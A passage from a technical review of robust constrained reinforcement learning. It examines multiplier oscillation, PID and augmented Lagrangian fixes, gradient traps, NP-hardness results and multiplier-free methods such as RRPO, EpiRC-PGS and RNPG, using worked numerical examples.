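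Convergence under such guarantees can be slow. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that a measure of the distance to the regularised solution shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per round, down to a floor proportional to η/τ. With τ = 0.01 and η = 0.0001, halving this measure takes about 700,000 rounds. A larger η or τ speeds this up, but a larger η raises the floor and a larger τ moves the regularised solution further from the true optimum.

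Lu and colleagues improve the rate by making K policy updates before each multiplier update. If the first policy is accurate enough, the number of gradient evaluations needed for an error of ε grows roughly as (1/ε)^(2 + 3/2^K). Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 3,000 times as many evaluations with K = 1, 240 times with K = 3, and close to 100 times with a large K. None of these three papers includes an adversary, so a duality gap does not arise.

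### Two players against one

The adversary and the multiplier both lower L, but each controls only its own variable. Game theorists would call them a team. The usual goal in such games is a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

*Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2021) presents a small game in which standard gradient methods fail. The game has two teams of two players, and every player picks heads or tails. If teammates match on both teams, the teams play matching pennies for one point. If teammates match on only one team, that team wins a smaller amount ω from the other. The only equilibrium has all four players choosing at random with equal odds. For small enough step sizes, gradient descent-ascent, in which every player follows its own gradient, almost never converges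 from a random start, and neither do three refinements of it. In experiments on a variant of the game, even the strategies averaged over training settled at points that were not equilibria.

Near the equilibrium, when one player leans towards heads, the teammate gains by leaning the same way, so small deviations grow. This part also applies to the adversary and the multiplier. In the two-state example, when λ is above 1, the adversary gains by raising p. A higher p increases the cost, so the multiplier gains by raising λ.

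The theorem doesn't apply here because it needs two players on each side. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, explain the failure by proving that two-against-two games are as hard to solve as games in general. A team facing a single opponent is easier. Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, give an algorithm for that case that comes within ε of an equilibrium in time polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game. The team members take independent gradient steps, and the opponent computes an exact best response after each step.

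For three-player training, this would mean fully retraining the agent after every small step by the adversary and the multiplier. The setting also doesn't quite fit, because every player in it can choose a new action in each state, whereas one λ applies to the whole run. The algorithm computes the opponent's equilibrium policy separately, with a linear program, rather than outputting the opponent's last best response. The hand-run cycle shows why, since the last best response there is always q = 0 or q = 1.

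Reaching an equilibrium does not guarantee a safe policy. At λ = 1, the two-state example has an equilibrium for every q between 8/51 and 8/17, each with the p that makes the cost exactly 17/9. Of these policies, only q = 8/17 stays within the budget under every p. According to the 2021 paper, an equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad for a team. When the team is the adversary and the multiplier, a bad equilibrium makes the agent look better than it is.

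The 2021 paper also proposes a fix from control theory. Each player keeps a slow-moving estimate of the equilibrium and adds a correction based on its distance from that estimate. With suitable settings, the players converge, but only if they start near an equilibrium, and choosing those settings can require knowing the equilibrium in advance.

### Learning speeds

Stooke and colleagues observe that when the multiplier changes slowly, as convergence proofs usually require, many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. In the warehouse cycle, slowing the multiplier a hundredfold keeps the cost swing the same size but makes it last ten times as long, so the robot spends about 260 rounds over budget at a stretch instead of 26.

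In the robot tasks of Stooke and colleagues, increasing the step size of the multiplier λ made the swings in cost shorter and smaller until they vanished. But λ then jumped between extremes, and the robots earned less reward.

The adversary's learning speed is a separate choice. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train a robot controller against a disturbance that learns faster, so that the disturbance stays close to its best response to the controller. They call this finite time-scale separation, because the ratio of the two speeds need not grow without limit. The method is guaranteed to converge, but only to a local equilibrium, and the game has no multiplier. *Taming the Adversary* describes how an adversary's faster learning leads to oversized disturbances. Oh and colleagues cap the disturbance, at 50 newtons for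 a simulated four-legged robot, which limits this problem.

Adding a multiplier makes a fast adversary riskier still. In the two-state example, let α, β and η be the step sizes of the agent, the adversary and the multiplier, and let all three take small gradient steps. Differentiating the update of λ once more gives

(λ − 1)″ = −η [ α (∂V/∂q)² − β (∂V/∂p)² ] (λ − 1).

The agent's term pulls λ back towards 1, and the adversary's term weakens that pull. If the adversary learns fast enough to make the bracket negative, λ moves away from 1 until p reaches one of its limits. At the equilibrium with p = 0.5, this requires the adversary to learn about 4.5 times as fast as the agent. Near the safe equilibrium, with p = 0.75 and q = 8/17, it only has to learn a little more than a quarter as fast as the agent.

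This favours an adversary that strengthens gradually, like the one Bossens proposes, because small steps keep β low. But even at β = 0 the equation describes an undamped oscillation, so a gradual adversary does not remove the multiplier's delay. A slow adversary may also lag far behind the true worst case, and the recorded cost would then be lower than the worst-case cost.

### PID control

Stooke and colleagues attack the delay directly. They replace the running total with a PID controller, which adds a term proportional to the present overrun and a term for its rate of increase:

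I ← max(0, I + V_c − d)

λ ← max(0, K_P (V_c − d) + K_I · I + K_D · max(0, V_c − previous V_c))

Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the usual multiplier. The proportional term adds K_P ∇V_c ∇V_cᵀ, which is never negative, to the friction A, and so supplies the friction that the warehouse example lacks. With K_P = 0.25 and K_I = 0.04, the cost swing in that example shrinks to about 7% of its previous size each cycle.

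In the experiments, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards high over a wide range of K_I. The derivative term also stopped the cost from overshooting the limit at the start, though Stooke and colleagues caution that it may be prone to instability. The settings depend on the units of reward. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, λ and every K must be multiplied by ten too. Stooke and colleagues propose avoiding this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient.

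*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes a remaining problem with the integral, which grows rapidly when the constraint is tight and the first policy is unsafe. The paper replaces the running total with a weighted average of overruns in which old ones fade. But λ can then stay positive only while the cost stays over budget. To hold λ at 5/3 in the warehouse with K_P + K_I = 1, the cost would have to remain 5/3 over budget. A plain running total can hold λ there with the cost on budget, which is why Stooke and colleagues keep it.

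PID control doesn't stop the flip in the hand-run cycle, because an agent that fully optimises for each λ still ends up at q = 0 or q = 1. PID control can also make the moving target worse. With q = 0.3, K_P = 1 and an accumulated part K_I · I = 1, λ is 1.04 if the adversary has chosen p = 0.75 and 0.91 if it has chosen p = 0.25. Each λ makes the p that produced it the adversary's best choice, so the controller keeps the adversary at whichever p it chose first.

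PID multipliers are still in use. Xu and colleagues used one in *TCRL*, their 2026 defence against falsified observations. Under their strongest attack, an agent with the same kind of multiplier but no robust training had an average cost of about 75, compared with 4 for *TCRL*. The multiplier could not correct for the attack because it responds only to costs measured during training, and the attack came afterwards.

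### Augmented Lagrangians

An older way to damp the oscillation is to subtract a quadratic penalty, (c/2)(V_c − d)², from L whenever the cost is over budget. The gradient then weights cost by λ + c(V_c − d), as it would with a proportional term with K_P = c. Stooke and colleagues cite an extra curvature term as a drawback of the penalty, but their own equations contain the same term within λ, which already includes K_P(V_c − d).

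The two methods differ when the agent takes many steps per round. The proportional term stays fixed during those steps, whereas the penalty shrinks as the agent reduces its cost, so the agent has a reason to stop near the budget. In the two-state example with p known to be 0.5 and c = 1, the cost of the best response at λ = 0.95 exceeds the budget by only 0.05. With a step size of 0.9, λ then moves to 0.995 and 0.9995 instead of cycling.

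The benefit is smaller against a Lagrangian adversary. At q = 0.3 and c = 1, the adversary still does best with p = 0.25, which hides the overrun, until λ reaches about 0.994. Bossens and Nitanda's augmented multiplier, described in the previous section, is closer to the proportional term because it computes the extra weight once per round.

### Keeping earlier policies

When the last policy may not be reliable, one option is to save policies during training and deploy the best one that meets the budget. In the hand-run cycle, that is "always a1", which guarantees only 1.455. The cost recorded in training doesn't reliably show whether a policy meets the budget, because a policy saved while λ was low may never have been tested under the high-cost dynamics. Each saved policy therefore needs a new test against a cost adversary.

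Training against saved policies can also produce a better adversary. Oh and colleagues point out that a disturbance trained against the final controller isn't necessarily the worst one for other control inputs. They therefore collect controllers from several stages of several training runs and train a new disturbance against all of them. Xu and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which an agent trained against one fixed attack has limited robustness to a different attacker.

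## Local minima and computational hardness

Training can stop oscillating without having found a good policy, because a gradient method stops wherever no small change improves its objective, and the best policy may be far away. For an agent that maximises L, such a point is a local maximum, known as a local minimum in papers that minimise cost. With one known model and a fixed λ, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where any policy with no upward slope in L is optimal as long as runs can start in every state. With an uncertainty set, the agent can get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the best policy.

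### When the two gradients cancel

Kitamura and colleagues (2024) constructed a four-state example with two possible models and separate worst cases for reward and cost. The version described here leaves out one small adjustment and turns their objective cost into a reward. A quarter of the runs start in each state.

- In state A, the agent can act boldly, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or cautiously, for neither. Both actions lead to B.
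- In state B, every step has a cost of 1 and no reward. The cautious action stays in B. The bold action returns to A under model 1 but stays in B under model 2.
- In states C and D, the agent's actions make no difference. Model 1 always moves to C, which has no reward or cost. Model 2 always moves to D, where each step has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1.

C and D are there to separate the two worst cases. Because of them, model 1 gives the lowest reward and model 2 the highest cost for every policy. With γ = 0.9, a budget of 9.75 and λ = 1, the values are:

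| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case cost | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious in A and B | 0.25 | 9.50 | 0.50 |
| Bold in A only | 0.50 | 9.75 | 0.50 |
| Bold in B only | 0.25 | 9.50 | 0.50 |
| Bold in A and B | 2.75 | 9.75 | 2.75 |

Suppose the agent is cautious everywhere. Boldness in A alone adds 0.25 to both reward and cost, which cancel at λ = 1. Boldness in B alone changes nothing, since a cautious agent earns nothing in A. Boldness in both raises L by 2.25, because under model 1 the agent now returns to A repeatedly to collect the reward. The cost adversary uses model 2, where the agent never returns to A and so incurs the cost of boldness there only once. The gradient at the cautious policy is still zero, because it measures the effect of each change separately.

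At this budget, every λ from 0 to 10 minimises the dual value and there is no duality gap, so the multiplier does not cause the problem.

A small random change that made the agent bolder in both states would still let it escape. Kitamura and colleagues prevent this by giving caution a small advantage δ, so that every small change lowers L. They prove in Theorem 1 that for any discount factor γ there is an example in which the trapped policy's L is at least 3γ / (16(1 − γ)) below the best L. At γ = 0.9 this gap is about 1.69, in a problem where no policy can earn more than 10.

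The printed proof uses δ = γ/4, which gives only a third of the stated loss. The loss in the example is (γ − 3δ) / (4(1 − γ)), so reaching the stated loss requires δ to be at most γ/12. The theorem still holds with this correction because any small positive δ creates the trap.

The theorem also assumes that λ is fixed. In the version above, updating λ would let the agent escape the cautious policy. That policy is under budget, so λ would fall. Once λ is below 1, boldness in A improves the agent's objective by itself, and boldness in B then improves it too. In other problems, updating λ is not guaranteed to provide an escape.

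The two-state example from the earlier sections has a milder trap, even though its uncertainty set is rectangular. With two separate adversaries, both q = 0 and q = 1 are local maxima of L for every λ between 2.01 and 3. At λ = 2.9, L is 1.678 at q = 0 and 1.777 at q = 1, but an agent taking small steps from q = 0 stays there. It moves only after λ passes 3, and then stays at q = 1 until λ drops below 2.01. An agent that finds its exact best response switches at λ = 27/11, about 2.45, so small gradient steps widen the swings in λ.

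### A trap without a budget

The 2024 paper proposed the epigraph form, described in the next section, to avoid gradient conflict. Its guarantee relied on a proof that a worst-case objective has no bad local minima if the agent follows the gradient of one worst-case model at a time. Kitamura and a different group of co-authors (2026) showed that this claim is false, using a counterexample with no constraint and only two possible models.

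One can picture the example as two rooms and a gate, where passing through the gate incurs a cost of 1. Runs start in each room with probability 0.45 and at the gate with probability 0.1. Under model 1, action a1 leads to room 1 from either room. Action a2 leads from room 1 through the gate to room 2, and in room 2 it keeps the agent there at no cost. Model 2 is the same with the rooms swapped. The agent tries to minimise its worst-case cost, with a discount factor of 0.9.

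If the agent always chooses a1, it incurs a cost only when it starts at the gate, which gives a cost of 0.1. If it always chooses a2, it also incurs a cost once when it starts in the wrong room, which raises the cost to 0.505. Always choosing a2 is nevertheless a strict local minimum.

To see why, suppose an agent that always chooses a2 starts choosing a1 1% of the time in room 2. Under model 1, the agent could have stayed there at no cost, but now it sometimes returns to room 1 and has to pass the gate again, which raises the cost by about 0.072. Under model 2, the same change delays the first toll and lowers the cost by about 0.0004, so the adversary picks model 1. If the agent makes the change in room 1 instead, the adversary picks model 2. If the agent raises the chance of a1 equally in both rooms, the worst-case cost climbs to about 1.94 before it falls to 0.1.

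Kitamura and colleagues prove that if a projected gradient method starts from "always a2" with a sufficiently small step size η, no action probability ever moves more than 3η from its starting value.

The example has no multiplier, so the trap comes from the agent and the adversary alone. Three-player training with a Lagrangian adversary contains a game of this kind at every fixed λ. The trap is possible because one choice of model determines what happens in both rooms, so the set of models isn't rectangular. A friction coefficient shared by a whole building links states in the same way, as do the scaling factors that Bossens and Nitanda use on cart-pole.

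The 2024 proof mishandles ties between models. When two models are equally bad for a policy, the policy counts as stationary if some weighted average of their gradients gives no direction of improvement. For example, if one model has a slope of 1 and the other a slope of −1, their average is zero even though neither slope is. The proof treated the smallest slope among the models as if it were the smallest among all the averages. The 2024 proof was meant to repair a 2023 proof by Wang, Ho and Petrik, which had bounded a non-negative quantity by a non-positive one.

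In an erratum, Kitamura and colleagues acknowledge that their main result, a guarantee of finding a near-optimal policy, is incorrect. The erratum doesn't affect the theorem on gradient conflict.

### How hard the problem is

A better algorithm can't avoid these difficulties in general. Kitamura and colleagues (2026) prove that even deciding whether a robust constrained problem has any policy within its budgets is NP-hard, including when the uncertainty set is finite and (s, a)-rectangular. No algorithm can therefore solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

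The proof translates a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a robust constrained problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and solving it means finding an assignment of true and false that satisfies them all. In the translation, the adversary sends the agent to one of the clauses. The agent picks one of the three variables in that clause and moves to the variable's state, where it remains and keeps choosing "true" or "false". Its policy there can't depend on which clause it came from, so it has to work as a single assignment for the whole puzzle.

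Each clause has its own cost function and budget. In a variable's state, a choice that satisfies the clause costs 1/(2 − γ) per step, and one that fails it costs 1. The costs make sending the agent to a clause the adversary's most harmful choice under that clause's cost function. At γ = 0.9, every budget is about 8.18. If the puzzle has a solution, some policy meets all the budgets exactly. If it has none, every policy has a worst-case cost of at least 8.55 on some clause. Deciding whether a policy can meet all the budgets therefore determines whether the puzzle has a solution.

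This construction needs one constraint per clause, so the number of constraints grows with the puzzle. With a single cost budget and a rectangular set, checking feasibility is easy, because the designer can solve an ordinary robust decision process for the policy with the lowest worst-case cost and compare that cost with d. The proof doesn't establish how hard it is to find the policy with the best worst-case reward within one budget. The erratum states that robust constrained problems are NP-hard even with rectangular sets, without specifying the number of constraints, but the proof behind that statement doesn't cover the single-budget problem that most of the methods in this report address.

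The computational difficulty comes from combining many constraints with uncertain dynamics. When the dynamics are known, a linear program finds the best policy under any number of cost budgets in polynomial time.

For uncertainty sets that aren't rectangular, the problem is hard even without a constraint. Given a finite list of models, it is NP-hard to find a policy whose worst-case cost is within a fixed distance of the best possible. At γ = 0.9, this holds for any distance below 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Evaluating a given policy is easy, since the program can try every model on the list. The list again grows with the puzzle, so the result doesn't show that the problem is hard with only two models, although two are enough to trap a gradient method. Hardness results also concern the worst instances, and a particular robot's problem may be much easier.

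### What dynamic programming can solve

One part of three-player training remains tractable. If λ is fixed, the set is (s, a)-rectangular and a single adversary attacks the Lagrangian, then r − λc is one reward and the game is an ordinary robust decision process. The best combined value W of each state satisfies

W(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) + γ · min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) W(s′) ].

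Dynamic programming starts from any guess for W and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the method cannot get stuck in a local maximum. At γ = 0.99, about 230 sweeps are enough to reduce the largest error to a tenth.

In the two-state example at λ = 2, every step in s0 has a combined reward of 1 − 2 = −1. The agent tries to leave, and the adversary chooses p = 0.75 to keep it there. The equation becomes W = −1 + 0.5(0.75W + 0.25 · 0.5W), so W = −16/9. Adding λd = 34/9 gives L = 2, the value of the single-adversary dual at λ = 2.

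The method doesn't carry over to two separate adversaries, because L then adds returns from two different models and no single recursion describes their sum. Searching for λ by small steps can fail even when the game is solved exactly for each λ. In the warehouse example, a multiplier that started at 2 decreased to zero, although L falls without limit once λ passes 25/11. Since λ is a single number, a designer can instead solve the game for a grid of values and compare the results.

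### Conditions that rule out traps

Neural networks rely on gradients, so it matters when a gradient method can do as well as dynamic programming. Kitamura and colleagues (2026) prove that a worst-case objective has no bad local minima if runs can start in every state and at least one of these conditions holds:

- For every policy, only one choice of transition probabilities is the worst.
- For every policy, one of the worst-case models gives every action in every state a value at least as low as the other worst-case models do.

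Both conditions prevent tied models from pushing the policy in opposite directions. Under the second condition, any action that looks better than the current policy under the most pessimistic model also looks better under every model tied with it. Both conditions fail in the toll-gate example because the two models tie at "always a2" but differ in which room is dangerous.

The second condition holds for (s, a)-rectangular sets, so a gradient method can solve the fixed-λ game above. It is not known whether one can always do so for s-rectangular sets. Dynamic programming handles those sets, and Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that gradient methods do too. However, their guarantee is of little use for planning a training run, because the number of updates it requires grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)^18, a factor of 10^36 at γ = 0.99.

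A designer can enforce the first condition by regularising the adversary, which means charging it for moving away from the nominal model. If the charge is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the adversary may choose any distribution over next states, its unique best choice is

p(s′) ∝ p̄(s′) · exp( −π(a | s) γ W(s′) / τ ).

The regularised adversary shifts probability smoothly towards states with a low combined value, which also removes the jumps described in the section on oscillation. In that section's example, a drop in the estimated reward of aisle B from 10.1 to 9.9 led the sorted-list adversary to raise B's probability from 45% to 75%. With γ/τ = 0.1 and an agent that always takes the action in question, the regularised adversary would raise it only from 60.2% to 60.7%.

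Penalising the adversary weakens the guarantee, because the agent trains against a penalised worst case rather than the true one. For convex sets that aren't rectangular, Kitamura and colleagues suggest a squared penalty on the distance from the nominal model. This makes the worst case unique only if τ is large enough, but a large τ keeps the adversary close to the nominal model, so the agent faces only mild disturbances.

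Regularisation doesn't remove gradient conflict between separate adversaries either. In the four-state example, the reward and cost adversaries each already have a unique worst-case model for every policy. The trap comes from adding their gradients, and the theorem covers only objectives with one worst-case model at a time.

### What the published rates prove

Bossens and Nitanda claim the strongest convergence rates for training the agent, adversary and multiplier together. With exact gradients, they state that the error in the robust Lagrangian shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T rounds, or exponentially if the objective includes an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. Their algorithm changes the policy, the dynamics and the multiplier λ in every round, but the main steps of the proof hold two of the three fixed.

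The bound on the adversary's error assumes a fixed policy and a fixed λ. The bound on the agent's error, which comes from the theory of ordinary decision processes, assumes fixed dynamics and a fixed λ. To connect the two, the proof replaces the real run with an imaginary one in which the dynamics and λ have their round-k values from the start, and gradient steps lead to the same policy as the real run after k rounds. The proof then applies the agent's bound to the imaginary run.

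But such a run exists for every policy and every k. One can work backwards from any policy, however bad, to a starting point from which a million gradient steps lead to it. If the bound held with the same constant for all starting points, every policy would be nearly optimal. The constant must therefore depend on where the imaginary run starts. The proof allows for the least favourable dynamics in the set but not for this dependence, so it doesn't establish that the error of the real run shrinks like 1/k.

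Bossens and Nitanda define the objective with a maximum over λ, which makes any policy that exceeds the budget infinitely bad. The lemma that relates this objective to the algorithm's progress omits the maximum and compares policies at the current λ. The error it bounds can be zero even if the game never converges. In the cycle worked out by hand for the two-state example, the agent and the adversary both play exact best responses, so this error is zero in every round, yet the policy jumps between q = 0 and q = 1 forever and exceeds the budget half the time.

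The exponential rate uses the same imaginary run and fixed λ. It also applies to the objective with the entropy bonus, and Bossens and Nitanda point out that the best policy for that objective may not be the best one without the bonus.

Even for a fixed λ and fixed dynamics, the rates are very slow. Suppose there are ten equally likely starting states, γ = 0.99, λ = 0, and the remaining constants are 1, their most favourable value. The 1/T bound then takes more than ten trillion rounds to fall below the largest possible difference between two policies, and the exponential bound takes about a billion rounds to halve.

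Bossens and Nitanda's analysis for sampled data is closer to the real game, because it follows the dynamics and multiplier as they change from round to round. Its bound on the average error over all rounds shrinks as 1/T^(1/3), where T is the number of samples. The guarantee uses the cost under the dynamics that the Lagrangian adversary chose, which may be well below the worst-case cost.

The theorem also requires the uncertainty set's radius to be on the order of (1 − γ) / (α log A), where α is the penalty strength from the training loop and A is the number of actions. At γ = 0.99, α is about 1.96 million, so with four actions the radius must be roughly four billionths. The smallest radius in Bossens's grid worlds was 0.03, which is millions of times larger.

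The proof has a gap here as well. It adds up the changes in the dynamics from round to round and replaces the total with the distance between the first and last dynamics. This is valid for an adversary that moves steadily in one direction, but one that switches back and forth can end up where it started, which makes the distance zero even when the total is large.

*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves only that its multiplier method converges to a stationary point, and Kitamura and colleagues (2024) note that this point need not be optimal.

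## Methods that do without a learned multiplier

Much of the trouble described so far comes from combining reward and cost using a multiplier that has to be learned. Some recent methods avoid a multiplier by computing the worst-case reward and the worst-case cost separately and improving one at a time. Another approach fixes the multiplier in advance at a high value.

### Improving whichever requirement fails

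Ma and colleagues start from CRPO, an algorithm for constrained problems with one known model. CRPO takes a step to lower the cost whenever the policy is over budget, and a step to raise the reward otherwise. Near the budget it switches back and forth, and it keeps no record of the best safe policy along the way. Their algorithm, rectified robust policy optimisation (RRPO), uses worst-case values and adds a stored reward level y. Each round works as follows:

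1. Estimate the policy's worst-case reward and worst-case cost.
2. If the cost exceeds the budget d by more than a tolerance δ, take a step that lowers the cost.
3. If the cost passes but the reward is more than δ below y, take a step that raises the reward.
4. If both pass, store the policy and set y to its reward.

A reward step multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ(s, a)/(1 − γ)), where Q is the worst-case reward that follows the action, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A cost step does the same, but with the worst-case cost in place of Q and a minus sign in the exponent.

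The printed listing doesn't change the policy in step 4. Run as written, it would keep the first policy that passes, because that policy would pass again in every later round. A working version also has to take a reward step there, as CRPO does, and the convergence proof assumes an update in every round.

With that repair, RRPO works well on the two-state example. The cost steps raise q when it is below 8/17, where the worst-case cost is over budget, and the reward steps lower it when it is above 8/17. With a small tolerance, the stored policy ends up close to the robust optimum, q = 8/17, which is not a best response at any λ. The duality gap causes no problem here because the program never adds the two values.

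The guarantee is weaker than this example suggests. Let c be the largest total variation distance between two models in the uncertainty set, which is the most probability that a change of model can shift. After T rounds, the expected worst-case reward of the stored policy is within O(1/√T) + O(c) of the best, and its cost is at most δ over budget. But δ also has to grow with c. One of the terms it must exceed is

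2ℓc / (1 − γ)²,

where ℓ measures how strongly the agent's visits to states respond to a change of model. In the two-state example, c is 0.5 and ℓ is about 0.4, so this term is 1.6, although no policy there exceeds the budget by more than 1/9. With a tolerance that large, every policy would pass. At γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying ℓc is 20,000.

The first version of the paper left out the dependence on c. The proof compares the best policy with the current one, and the two may have different worst-case models. A lemma handled this difference incorrectly in cases where the best policy's actions look worse than the current ones. Comments on OpenReview, a public reviewing site, revealed the mistake, and Ma and colleagues thank Arnob Ghosh and Toshinori Kitamura, who work on competing methods. The corrected proof accounts for the difference with the term in c. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge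 that an algorithm trained only on the nominal model should have an error of the same kind. The theorem therefore doesn't show that robust training helps, and the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

In a grid world of 4 by 6 cells, the agent receives a reward of 1 at the target, -1 on certain blocks and -0.1 elsewhere. Hitting a block or leaving the grid incurs a constraint cost of 1, and the budget is 0.2. The agent trains without slipping, but in the test each move may slip. CRPO learned the shortest path, which risks breaking the constraint when the floor is slippery, and RRPO learned a longer, safer one. The other test is mountain car, where a car must climb a hill and incurs a cost whenever its speed exceeds 0.06. Both algorithms reached the goal under normal gravity, but RRPO incurred much less cost when gravity rose from 0.0025 to 0.003. Since CRPO doesn't learn a multiplier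 either, these tests show the value of worst-case estimates but don't test the effect of learning a multiplier.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with an energy limit, RRPO earned more reward within the limit than a robust method with a learned multiplier. A robust method without a constraint earned the most reward but exceeded the limit. Ma and colleagues also ran CRPO with worst-case estimates. The reward of its final policy varied much more than RRPO's, partly because CRPO picks that policy at random from those it has visited.

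### Searching over a reward target

The epigraph form turns the reward into a second constraint. For a target y, Kitamura and colleagues ask whether any policy can guarantee a reward of y within the budget. In the sign convention used here, they measure a policy by its larger violation,

Δ(π, y) = max( y − min over p of V_r, max over p of V_c − d ).

If the smallest attainable Δ is zero or less, the target is attainable and the search raises it. Otherwise, the search lowers it. The highest attainable target equals the value of the robust constrained problem, whether or not strong duality holds.

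Their algorithm, EpiRC-PGS, halves the range of possible targets each time. In the two-state example the range is 0 to 2, and the search goes as follows:

| Target y | Attainable? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 to 2 |
| 1.5 | yes | 1.5 to 2 |
| 1.75 | no | 1.5 to 1.75 |
| 1.625 | yes | 1.625 to 1.75 |
| 1.6875 | yes | 1.6875 to 1.75 |

At y = 1.75, the agent's best q is about 0.41, which falls short of the target by 0.014 and exceeds the budget by the same amount. The true optimum, 1.7, stays inside the range throughout.

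Each row needs its own training run. At every step, the program follows only the gradient of the larger violation, so the two gradients can't cancel. In the four-state example from the previous section, a target of 2 makes the reward shortfall the larger violation at the cautious policy. The agent then becomes bold in A, which makes it worthwhile to be bold in B too, and it escapes the trap.

After the erratum, these inner runs are no longer guaranteed to find the smallest Δ, but the two problems are still equivalent. If every inner run comes within ε₁ of the smallest Δ and every evaluation is accurate to ε₂, then after K halvings the final policy is still guaranteed to be within 2(ε₁ + ε₂) + 2^(−K)/(1 − γ) of the optimum in both reward and cost.

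A successful inner run is also more conclusive than a failed one. Finding a policy with Δ ≤ 0 proves that the target is attainable, provided that the policy is evaluated accurately. A run that finds no such policy may have got stuck, in which case the search discards all higher targets without justification and the designer gets a safe policy that earns less than it could.

Kitamura and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated problems with five constraints, averaging over ten runs. It quickly found policies with low objective cost that met the constraints, while the multiplier methods failed to do so in some settings. They describe the results as near-optimal, but computed the optimum only for the problem with a single known model.

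### Dropping the search

Ganguly and colleagues (2025) avoid the repeated runs with an algorithm called RNPG. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is equivalent to minimising

max( (1/(1 − γ) − V_r) / w, V_c − d )

with worst-case values of V_r and V_c and a fixed number w. The first term is the shortfall from the highest conceivable reward, and a large w makes it small. With w = 2/((1 − γ)ε), it never exceeds ε/2. Whenever the cost is further over budget than that, the program lowers the cost, and once the cost is within budget it raises the reward. The exact minimiser earns at least as much as the best safe policy and is at most ε over budget.

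Dividing the reward term by w also divides its gradient by w. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, w is 200, so with the same step size, reward steps are 200 times smaller than cost steps.

On four test problems, EpiRC-PGS took between 1.9 and 3.9 times as long as RNPG at γ = 0.9, and between 2.8 and 6 times as long at γ = 0.995. Part of this difference depends on the settings, since EpiRC-PGS tried ten targets with 100 updates each. On a cart-pole task with neural networks, RNPG was the only method that stayed within the budget in testing. The conditional result above allows small errors in the estimates, so Ganguly and colleagues go too far when they object that a binary search works only with perfect ones. However, the result doesn't cover a noisy estimate that is occasionally far off.

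RNPG is claimed to find a policy within the budget and within ε of the best reward after O(1/ε²) updates. Like the withdrawn guarantee, this claim requires a gradient method that finds the best policy for a maximum of several worst-case values. Such a method would conflict with the NP-hardness result of Kitamura and colleagues (2026) for problems with many constraints.

RNPG's guarantee assumes a safety margin ξ, but this assumption doesn't remove the conflict. In the translated logic puzzles from the previous section, raising all the budgets from 8.18 to 8.3 gives the solvable puzzles a margin of about 0.12 and leaves the others infeasible. If its number of updates grew only polynomially with the size of the problem, RNPG could solve these puzzles efficiently, which is impossible unless P = NP.

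This argument doesn't apply with a single budget, but the margin still limits which problems the result covers. Ganguly and colleagues assume that the optimal policy itself stays below the budget by ξ. Small changes to that policy would then also stay within the budget, so none of them can raise the worst-case reward. By the 2026 theorem on traps, if the set is rectangular and runs can start in every state, a policy that no small change can improve has the highest worst-case reward of any policy, within the budget or not. The assumption therefore holds only in problems where the budget doesn't reduce the best attainable reward. It fails in the two-state example, where the robust optimum uses the whole budget. Ganguly and colleagues also give a version that doesn't require knowing ξ, which allows the policy to exceed the budget by ε and takes O(1/ε⁴) updates.

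### A fixed penalty above the budget

With the rectified penalty of Ganguly and colleagues (2026), which has a fixed weight w, the agent maximises, and an adversary minimises,

V_r − w · max(0, V_c − d).

For the warehouse policy from the section on adversaries, this equals 20 when the wheels spin and 45 − 6w when the brakes fail. Any w above 25/6 makes the adversary choose the brakes. It keeps choosing them as long as the policy remains vulnerable, because w can't fall to zero as λ did.

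In the two-state example with separate adversaries for reward and cost, a penalty that starts at the budget also makes q = 8/17 the agent's best policy for any w above 2.7, which no multiplier can do. If q is lower, the penalty outweighs the extra reward, and if q is higher, the agent loses reward with no penalty left to avoid.

With a single adversary, as here, the solution is not quite safe for any finite w. At w = 30, the best policy has q ≈ 0.44, which exceeds the budget by 0.006 when p = 0.75. The higher reward at that p offsets the small penalty, so the adversary does equally well by lowering the reward instead. The overrun shrinks roughly as 0.19/w.

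The full method, RHC-UCRL, must also learn the dynamics. The next state is an unknown function f(s, a, ā) plus noise, where s is the current state, a is the agent's action and ā is the adversary's. After each episode, RHC-UCRL fits a model with error bands to the data. It then chooses the agent's policy under the most favourable dynamics within the bands and the adversary's policy under the least favourable. Using favourable dynamics for the agent's policy encourages the agent to explore.

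The analysis bounds the total regret R over T episodes, meaning the worst-case reward lost compared with the best safe policy. It also bounds V, the sum of all cost overruns against the adversary's chosen policies. Episodes within the budget can't offset those over it. The bounds are

R = O( (L_r + wL_u) · β^H · C^H · H^1.5 · √(TΓ) )

V = O( L_u · β^H · C^H · (1 + α) · H^1.5 · √(TΓ) ),

where H is the episode length, β the width of the error bands and Γ a measure of how hard the dynamics are to learn. L_r and L_u limit how abruptly reward and cost can change, and C combines similar limits for the dynamics and the policies. The weight w is T^κ, with κ between 0 and 1/2.

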